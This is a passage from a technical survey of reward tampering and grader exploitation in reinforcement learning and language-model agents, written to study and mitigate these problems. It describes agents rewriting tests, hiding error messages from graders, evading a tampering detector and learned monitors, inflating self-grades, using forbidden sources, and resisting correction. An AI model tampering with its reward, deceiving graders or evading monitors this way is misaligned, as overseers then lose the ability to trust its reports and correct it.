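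REALab is a simulator that stores feedback in simulated physical objects the agent can pick up. The agent moves around a 3D world collecting apples, and a "register" made of two blocks stores its feedback as the distance between them. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings as well.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use this setting to test a training method. The supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences. The agent maximises approval one step at a time, a form of myopic training. It draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi$, performs the first, $a$, and asks the supervisor to score the second, $k$. It then updates the policy using the score for $k$.

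Assume that tampering adds the same amount $c_{s'}$ to the answer to any query. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The second term splits into two factors because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the average update is the same as it would be without tampering.

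Suppose an agent works or tampers with equal probability, the supervisor gives work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the agent receives feedback on the action it took, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, every query receives the extra 10 half of the time. Queries about work then average 6 and queries about tampering average 5, so work keeps its lead of 1.

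In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
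| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent sought out the registers and neglected the apples. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled examples to detect tampering, and it caught every tampering episode of an agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

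The approval agents without decoupling gathered apples and tampered only if their route happened to pass a register. This is a small-scale example of agents exploiting an opportunity they come across partway through a task. Most of the fall in tampering came from approval and one-step optimisation, and adding decoupling cut the remaining rate by more than half.

These results depend on a very good supervisor. The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A coding agent would need a judge who could say at step 20 how good each possible command is, and a single pass or fail at the end doesn't contain this information. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the score specifically for queries about itself, as when an agent leaves a note persuading the reviewer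 that editing tests is good practice. Tests that always pass also break the assumption, but less harmfully. They give every query the same score, so the average update is zero, and the agent learns nothing while they are in place but isn't pushed towards tampering.

### Drawing the reward function as a variable

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward function its own variable. At step $t$ the agent observes the reward

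$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ specifies the reward function in force at that moment, such as the current contents of a test file. The designer wants $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. A distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$ describes how the function in force changes, whether through the agent's actions or through corrections by the user. The designer also has to state the conditions under which the function should come to match the intended one, for instance that the agent leaves the test file alone. Tampering with the reward function means influencing it by breaking those conditions.

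They analyse this model with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward, a circle for every other variable, and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. The diagram gives a simple test for this, because such an incentive is possible only if the variable lies on a directed path from an action to a reward. The repair task has at least these two paths:

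$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The left path runs through the state of the program and represents honest work. The right path runs through the tests.

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify the observations that the function receives. In a gridworld by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that should collect diamonds can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. To model this, they let the observation be $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how observations depend on the features of the state that matter for the task. This adds the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. A coding agent would follow that path if it left the tests intact but edited a log file that the tests read.

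Kumar and colleagues argue that tampering with a function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, as long as the observed feedback is the same. They are right about the scores, but the remedies differ. A reward function computed from the whole history could, in principle, give no reward to an agent that had taped pictures to its lens, but it couldn't penalize an agent for replacing the function, because the replacement would then determine the reward. Another remedy for falsified inputs is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, since an agent that taped up the pictures still has the information that no diamonds are there. This requires an accurate way to read the agent's beliefs.

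### Judging the future by today's reward function

The main remedy for tampering with the reward function itself is current-reward-function optimisation. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. In planning at step $k$, a standard agent maximises the left-hand sum below, while the modified agent maximises the right-hand sum.

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

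The modified agent differs from the standard agent only in the subscript on $\Theta$. It evaluates every future state with the current reward function instead of the one that will be in force at that time.

Suppose the test file in the repair task becomes writable at step 25. The modified agent predicts the outcome of two options: rewriting the tests and leaving the bug, or continuing the repair. It then scores the final program in each case using the tests as they stand at step 25. The unrepaired program scores 0 and the repaired one scores 0.6 on average, so the agent continues the repair. Rewriting the file can't raise either score, because both are computed with the tests that existed before the agent made its decision.

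One path through the reward function remains. If the tests change at step 25, the agent will pursue a different goal from step 26, which affects the final program. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its current reward function. This discourages the agent from tampering with the tests, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist corrections by the designer. An agent can instead plan as if it will keep pursuing its current goal even if the reward function changes. No path then runs from $\Theta_{t+1}$ to anything it is maximising, so it has no incentive to change the function or protect it.

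In another gridworld, the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. A user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also use two switches to change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

| Agent | Best behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipates later changes of goal | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
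| Current function, ignores later changes of goal | Doesn't avoid the user or use the switches, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence of the intended reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the last row has no reward function to tamper with, but its designer must specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If that specification is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative.

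Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of the third kind has no incentive to influence its reward function if the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition fails if people can inspect the reward function, since the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The method does not correct a reward function that is already wrong, so tests that miss a bug still reward a program with that bug. It does not undo changes to the function either. If the tests have been replaced by step 26, whether by accident or during exploration, the agent at step 26 uses the replacement as its current reward function. The method also requires an agent that can predict the results of its actions and run the reward function on those predictions. The usual training update for language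 models does not include this step, because it uses whatever score the grader returned. A developer can get part of the effect by keeping a copy of the original tests and running it on the final program, but the copy still gives the wrong answer if the agent has altered the packages that the tests depend on.

### Screening what an agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea into a working training method. The method wraps an ordinary learner that stores experience in a buffer and trains on samples from it. It filters new experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, before they enter the buffer.

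The decision takes four steps:

1. The method copies the agent and trains the copy for a while on the existing buffer.
2. It trains a second copy for equally long on the buffer plus the new experience.
3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, which it holds fixed for the comparison.
4. It admits the new experience only if the second policy scores at least as well as the first.

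An experience that would teach the agent to tamper should fail this test, because the agent's current reward model doesn't reward tampering. This requires that the model first be trained on data with no hacking in it. If the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, admitting an experience can lower the true return of the predicted policy by at most $2\varepsilon$, since each of the two scores can be off by $\varepsilon$.

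The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs in each. In one gridworld the task is to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of +5, and an agent that keeps collecting it moves the box down. In one of the robot tasks, an arm receives a bonus of 50 for holding still in a small region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners hacked these rewards. In all seven environments, the agents with screening did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training with screening took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

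It is less clear how much of this comes from the screening. A simpler method, which freezes the reward model after the initial training and screens nothing out, did as well as agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. In the sixth, where an agent could take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor was absent, the frozen model failed badly and the screened agent didn't. In the seventh, a bucket made every cell look like a watered tomato. The screening worked there only because the experimenters supplied a model of the world that was unaffected by the bucket, so the comparison isn't fair.

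The same paper also tests whether a penalty on visit counts, like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, could have worked in the four gridworlds. For each run, the test is whether any strength of penalty would rank the best honest policy above both the hacking policy and the cautious policy learned in the initial training. A penalty strong enough to rule out the hack often ruled out the honest improvement too. In a gridworld where a switch inflates the observed reward for rocks, no strength worked in any run. In the box-moving task, one worked in at most six runs out of ten.

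The screening can miss steps in an exploit that takes several. To save time, the method checks only experiences whose reward differs from the model's prediction. In the repair task, the build earns no reward, as predicted, so it would enter the buffer unchecked, and screening could begin only when the rewritten tests earned a reward. Early versions also sometimes missed a second hacking step in an episode after rejecting the first, because nothing in the buffer connected the second step to the start. The final version restarts the environment after every rejection, which is easy in a gridworld but may not be possible on a live server.

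### When the grader is a person

A person who grades an agent can change too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward MDP,

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

Each $\theta$ is a possible cognitive state of the person, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_\theta$ is how the person would rate things while in that state. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ lets the AI system's actions change both the world and the person.

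A person's original preferences aren't always the right ones to grade by, unlike the original tests in the test file, which are right because the designer intended them. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him gives a positive total from the third step on. If it scores every step by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob was a believer to begin with, scoring by his initial preferences makes the system keep him one, and pull him back if he ever changes his mind.

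Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences is close to judging them by today's reward function, and Carroll and colleagues show that a system that does this can still change the person. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, which turns him into someone who is unhappy with the result. The system has no control incentive, because it gains nothing from changing his preferences, but it still changes them as a side effect of giving him what he asked for.

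They compare eight objectives of this kind, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The standard way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles an objective that uses the person's final preferences, since raters judge a response after reading it. Such an objective rewards anything that wins the rater over by the end, including flattering the rater or hiding information. One of the overly cautious objectives accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out every policy except doing nothing.

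### When tampering always wins

A missing path in a causal diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper, but a path that is present doesn't prove that there is one. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which tampering is certain to be the best choice. Wireheading is an older name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal. They consider a POMDP with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ and a proxy reward that depends only on the observation and lies between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

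- Some tampering action $a_w$ always gives an expected reward of 1.
- Every honest action gives an expected reward of at most $r$, where $r < 1$.
- The action $a_w$ is available in every state.

The lemma is that $a_w$ then has a strictly higher value than any honest action $a$ in every state. An agent that tampers at every step receives $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can do better, so this is the best possible value $V^*$ from any state. An agent that acts honestly once and then does as well as possible receives at most $r$ now and $V^*$, discounted by one step, afterwards. Writing $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best value achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$,

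$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r = 0.6$, tampering has a value of 100 and an honest step has a value of at most 99.6. The gap is small because the agent can go back to tampering after one honest step.

The third assumption requires that tampering always be possible, but the repair task begins with a test file that the agent can't write to. In that state $a_w$ doesn't exist, so the lemma's comparison doesn't apply. The agent must instead choose whether to spend steps reaching a state where it can tamper, and honest work can be the better choice. If honest work earns 0.6 per step and reaching such a state takes two unrewarded steps, an agent with three steps left earns 1.8 by working and only 1 by trying to tamper. The better choice depends on how soon and how reliably the agent can reach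 that state, and neither quantity appears in the lemma. The lemma also assumes a reward at every step, whereas coding agents often receive a single score at the end.

Africa and Ting's experiment fits the assumptions much better, because the model tampers by writing down a high grade. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each task had three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE.

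The effect was clearest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, both were about 0.20. On film reviews, grades in the third condition exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn to tamper without abandoning the task.

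The second condition is the most informative because it separates the effect of the incentive from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, self-grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the incentive accounts for around 0.37 of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the external score measures word overlap with a reference summary, which can be low even for a good summary. On the other two tasks, the gap in the second condition was near zero or negative, so overconfidence can't explain the inflation there. However, both models are small, and in every round they could tamper from the start in a single step. The experiment therefore supports the lemma where its assumptions hold, but it didn't test exploits that need preparation.

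### Tampering as a special case of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as ordinary reward hacking once the state includes its effects, so they see no need for a separate theory. They call the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward somewhat imprecise, and point out that a corrupt-reward MDP covers both. Everitt and colleagues had used this model in 2017 to describe the boat that circled for powerups, which exploited a badly chosen score without changing the scoring program.

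The objection succeeds against the corrupt-reward MDP. The paper that introduced this model notes that it could also be defined by a true and an observed reward function, without $C$. These are an ordinary pair of reward functions, so the definition of a hackable pair applies to them directly.

The diagrams are harder to absorb. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues argue that a standard MDP can't even identify tampering with the reward function, because it doesn't specify which part of the state is the reward function or which conditions the designer was relying on. If the program, the tests and the file permissions are all part of one state variable, the only path from action to reward is $A \to S \to R$. Honest work and tampering both use it, and cutting it would leave the agent unable to earn anything. Separate variables give the designer a choice of links to cut:

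| Link in the repair task | A way to cut it |
|---|---|
| From the agent's actions to the test file | Add the tests after the agent has finished |
| From the changed test file to the score | Grade with a saved copy of the original tests |
| From the agent's actions to what the tests read | Run the tests on a clean machine |
| From an action to the feedback on that same action | Ask the supervisor about an independently drawn action |

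Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. The returns of whole policies are enough to determine whether a pair of rewards is hackable, so the diagram adds nothing there. But two training set-ups can have equally hackable rewards and need different repairs, and we can't tell from the returns which repair is needed.

Choosing which link to cut is also easier than keeping it cut. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they prefer to change what the agent maximises. When the grader is a person, even a complete diagram isn't enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding the person's cognitive state to the MDP's state doesn't settle whether to count Bob's preferences from before or after the conspiracy theories.

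Each arrow missing from a diagram is an assumption about the environment, and a designer who didn't know that the build script could reset permissions might leave out the arrow from the agent's actions to the test file. Even with that arrow, the diagram doesn't show when the agent becomes able to change the file. An arrow means only that one variable can influence another, so a designer who knew about the script would draw it at every step, including those at which the file is still read-only. When the file becomes writable depends on the transition probabilities, which the test for control incentives doesn't use.

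## The view that the trouble lies in what the grader cannot see

An agent can exploit a grader without tampering with it. Even if the test file in the repair task is read-only, the agent can pass every test without fixing the bug, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The grader sees only that the tests passed, whether or not the bug was fixed. On a third view, the main weakness in grading long episodes is that the grader sees little of what the agent does, so training favours whatever looks good in the visible part.

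### Grading from a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this problem for training on human preferences. The agent sees the full state, but the person who compares its trajectories doesn't. An observation function $O$ turns each trajectory $\tau$ into what the person sees. The person then forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ about which trajectory really occurred, and judges it by the true return $G$ they expect under that belief:

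$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

The standard training method assumes that the grader saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, the method maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return $J(\pi)$.

The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$, to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

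- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

An agent that overjustifies gives the person a more accurate picture, but gives up too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

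They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training picks the best-looking policy, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, and that policy looks better than an optimal policy $\pi^*$ but performs worse. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$. Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so it must raise $\bar{E}^+$ or lower $\bar{E}^-$. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ is deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has risen too. A fall in $\bar{E}^-$ is overjustification, because $J$ has fallen.

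### The terminal log, worked through

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit that needs those drivers) normally, or try to install it with an option that discards error messages. The person sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 if the log shows the error and $5 + r$ if the agent hid it. The installation succeeds with probability $p$.

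A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. Either the agent stopped there, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let $q$ be the probability that the person gives to a hidden failure. The two ways of installing CUDA look different only when the installation fails. The person then judges a visible error at $-5$ and a silent log at $-q(5+r)$, so hiding the error looks better whenever

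$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, hiding failures is worthwhile for the agent unless the person is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The table gives the true and judged returns for $r = 1$ in two cases.

| Policy | True, $p=0.5$ | Judged, $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ | True, $p=0.1$ | Judged, $p=0.1$, $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
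| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When $p = 0.5$, logging errors is best but discarding them looks best, which leads to deceptive inflation. When $p = 0.1$, the agent should stop. But stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious person marks down. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show that it hid nothing.

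Making the grader more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If $p$ is below 1/3, stopping is best, but discarding errors always looks better to the grader because it leaves the same log as stopping when the installation fails and a visible success when it works. No value of $q$ then leads training to the right policy.

In a second example, too, no level of trust leads the agent to do the right thing, which is to install the package NumPy quietly. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on long logs, which the person dislikes. If the person tends to assume that silence means success, the agent skips the installation. If they don't, it produces the long logs. With $p = 0.5$ and a penalty of 1 for the long logs, the agent switches between these two behaviors at a trust level of 0.3.

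Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the ratings of a simulated person. The results matched the theory exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the derivation, but it isn't evidence about how language models behave.

### How wrong the grader has to be

Let $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ be the evaluation error of a policy. If $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks at least as good as every other policy, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \ge J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. Writing each side as $J + \Delta$ and rearranging gives

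$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}}).$$

A worse policy can therefore look best only if the grader's error raises its score, relative to the better policy's, by at least the difference in their true returns. In the CUDA example with $p = 0.5$, the error raises the relative score of hiding by 1.5, and the true return from hiding is 0.5 lower.

The inequality holds for any proxy and any true return, so it doesn't depend on hidden information. If the state includes the whole history, $J_{\text{obs}}$ is an ordinary proxy return, and the definition of a hackable pair covers it. Lang and colleagues add that the error arises because the grader can't tell certain trajectories apart.

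The error also requires the grader's beliefs about the policy to be out of date. If the agent always attempts the installation and discards errors, a silent log always means failure, and a person who knew this would set $q$ to 1. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge it correctly on average, though they consider this case unrealistic.

A more practical remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the person could and couldn't see. Even if the algorithm also knows the person's beliefs exactly, some ambiguity can remain. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the ratings depend only on a weighted average of the rewards for these two outcomes. A learned reward could greatly overvalue success with errors discarded, undervalue ordinary success to compensate, and still fit every rating.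 In four small test cases, the standard method always learned a wrong policy, while the corrected method learned the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't determine the answer.

### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

Instead of modelling a fixed person's beliefs, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second model that adapts to the agent. Their game has three steps:

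1. The agent produces a trajectory $\tau$. The task grader sees only $o = O(\tau)$ and gives the reward $R_{\text{obs}}(o)$.
2. A monitor reads the whole trajectory and writes a critique $k$, which either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that there was none.
3. A fixed verifier checks the critique against the trajectory and gives it a score $V(\tau, o, k)$.

The monitor's payoff is the average of $V$. The agent's payoff is

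$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{obs}}(o) - \lambda V(\tau, o, k)\big],$$

where $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the penalty. A perfect verifier $V^*$ gives $+c$ to a critique that correctly exposes deception, 0 to a correct report that there was none, and $-c$ to anything else, including a false accusation or a missed deception.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which the monitor chooses the highest-scoring critique after every possible trajectory, even those the agent never produces, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. Li and colleagues prove that a finite game always has such an equilibrium. Once the monitor's best critique of each trajectory is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem, which has a best policy.

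They call an equilibrium faithful if the monitor is always right and the agent never deceives. Suppose that some truly best policy $\pi^*$ involves no deception. With a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is faithful if every policy $\pi$ that sometimes deceives satisfies

$$\lambda\, c\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{deception}) > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

The proof compares the agent's payoffs. The perfect verifier gives the highest score to correct critiques, so the monitor catches every deception. Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi$ then changes the agent's payoff by

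$$\big[J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)\big] - \lambda\, c\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{deception}).$$

The first bracket is at most zero because $\pi^*$ is truly best, and the condition makes the rest negative, so the agent loses by deceiving. In the CUDA example with $p = q = 0.5$, discarding errors hides a failure in half of all episodes and gains 1.5 in evaluation error, so the condition requires $\lambda c > 3$. A penalty above 2 would be enough in practice, because discarding errors raises the judged return by only 1.

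A real verifier makes mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between its average score and the perfect score, over every trajectory and critique. Under perfect scoring, a correct critique beats any incorrect critique of the same trajectory by at least $c$. Errors can lower the correct critique's score by up to $\varepsilon$ and raise an incorrect one's by up to $\varepsilon$, which leaves a lead of at least $c - 2\varepsilon$. The monitor therefore still prefers correct critiques if $\varepsilon < c/2$. With a similar condition on the size of the penalty, every equilibrium remains faithful.

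### What a perfect verifier assumes away

In the theory, the monitor and the verifier see the complete trajectory, including every state of the environment. In practice they read a transcript, so they can't detect a side effect that doesn't appear in it. A perfect verifier must also be able to tell every true accusation from a false one. This is close to the ability that the designer lacked, although checking a specific accusation is usually easier than searching a long transcript for misbehaviour.

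The penalty condition also limits the theorem to deception, because it assumes that no honest policy is more overrated than $\pi^*$. Li and colleagues write that $\lambda$ only has to be large enough, but no fixed $\lambda$ is large enough if such a policy exists. Suppose an agent does careless work in good faith and the tests miss its bugs. A policy that almost always behaves this way but deceives once in a million episodes gains a lot from evaluation error and incurs almost no penalty, so it violates the condition.

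### The experiments

In practice, the monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, and explain how the two are connected. A program checks that the quotations are real, and a language model judges whether they support the explanation. Training updates the monitor more often than the agent so the monitor can keep up.

Li and colleagues tested three small models on three tasks. In the role-play task, the agent has a hidden motive or has made a mistake, and a user asks about it. In the search task, the agent can consult a forbidden source that contains the answers. In the shopping task, it has two restricted tools that shorten the work. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest model.

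| Training | Deceptive replies in role-play | Search success without the forbidden source | Use of the forbidden source | Shopping success without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | 30.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus general safety training | 18.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Agent monitors itself | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
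| Fixed monitor | 80.1% | 35.1% | 37.0% | 76.6% |
| Monitor and verifier, monitor not trained | 96.6% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| Full game | 7.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Full game with a smaller 3B monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The full game did best on every measure, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. Training the monitor made the largest difference in the role-play. Against a fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose, because deceptive replies that the monitor missed earned rewards and became more common.

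The margin on the 7.2% is about 18 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised use of the forbidden source to nearly 100% in all three models, but deception in the role-play fell in both Qwen models. The search and shopping columns mostly measure rule-breaking, not concealment. For example, after ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B used the forbidden source in every search episode but disguised it as a normal search in only 5.2% of them.

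The experiments don't establish that $\varepsilon$ was below $c/2$ either. Li and colleagues report an error of $0.176c$ for their best verifier, doubling its 8.8% rate of rejecting valid accusations because each such mistake turns $+c$ into $-c$. But this is an average, and the theorem requires a bound for every trajectory. If the verifier always rejects the correct accusation for one kind of deception, $\varepsilon$ is $2c$ however rare that deception was in the sample, and training can make it common. The scoring scale also differs from the theory's, because an unsupported accusation scores 0 instead of $-c$. On an honest trajectory, the monitor therefore scores no better for telling the truth than for making a vague accusation, although the vague accusation doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

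### Penalties from a monitor during training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked more closely at monitors that stay fixed during training in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They gave a small language model tasks with known loopholes and mostly used the monitor to lower the model's reward when a response looked like hacking. The monitors were either language models or classifiers that read the trained model's internal activations. The trained model often kept hacking in ways that the monitor missed, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was during training.

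Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as realistic monitors of similar accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. Weak penalties left the hacking in place, while strong ones could train the model to avoid detection. The study used only one model, which gave single responses, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave if it had many steps in which to learn about its monitor.

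### Mistakes that an agent can predict

Another theorem formalizes the difference between random and predictable mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an agent that answers questions about facts its evaluator may be unable to observe. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict $E$ and 0 otherwise. An answer about a fact $Y$ is honest if it gives the value of $Y$ that the agent considers most likely.

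The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training and some information $x$ available to the agent,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x).$$

Friedl and colleagues prove that when the best prediction of the grader's verdict differs from the best guess at the truth, every agent with the best possible score is dishonest, because it answers with the verdict it predicts.

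Suppose a coding agent is certain that its program contains a bug, and a reviewer asks whether the program is correct. If the reviewer overlooks this kind of bug 90% of the time, answering "yes" scores 0.9 on average and answering "no" scores 0.1. If the reviewer instead gives the wrong verdict at random in 10% of cases, "no" scores 0.9 on average and "yes" scores 0.1. Random mistakes add noise to the reward, but the honest answer still scores higher on average.

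Removing every mistake from the training data doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, telling the truth and predicting the evaluator's verdict earn the same score throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor any of the best-scoring agents over the others may then produce either an honest agent or one that predicts the verdict. This result is weaker because it establishes only a risk of dishonesty.

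The theorem on learnable mistakes doesn't cover a forty-step episode, because it assumes a single decision that affects the score directly, without first changing the environment. Part of the argument still applies, since a report that matches the grader's verdict scores best however many steps come before it. But the restriction matters for the claim that the agent knows better, because Friedl and colleagues infer an agent's beliefs from its ability to perform well in every variation of the environment, and they rely on a result that covers only single decisions of that kind.

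### Coverage and the number of tools

None of these models gives a reason why agents should be harder to grade than chatbots. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer one, adapted from an economic theory of employees whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a piece of work has $N \ge 2$ dimensions.
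2. The evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With $T$ tools, $N \ge T + \alpha\,T(T-1)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact.

Effort $e_i$ on dimension $i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns, and the designer values this dimension at $w_i$. The agent acts as if its value were

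$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \eta r_i + (1-\eta) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\eta) w_i & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

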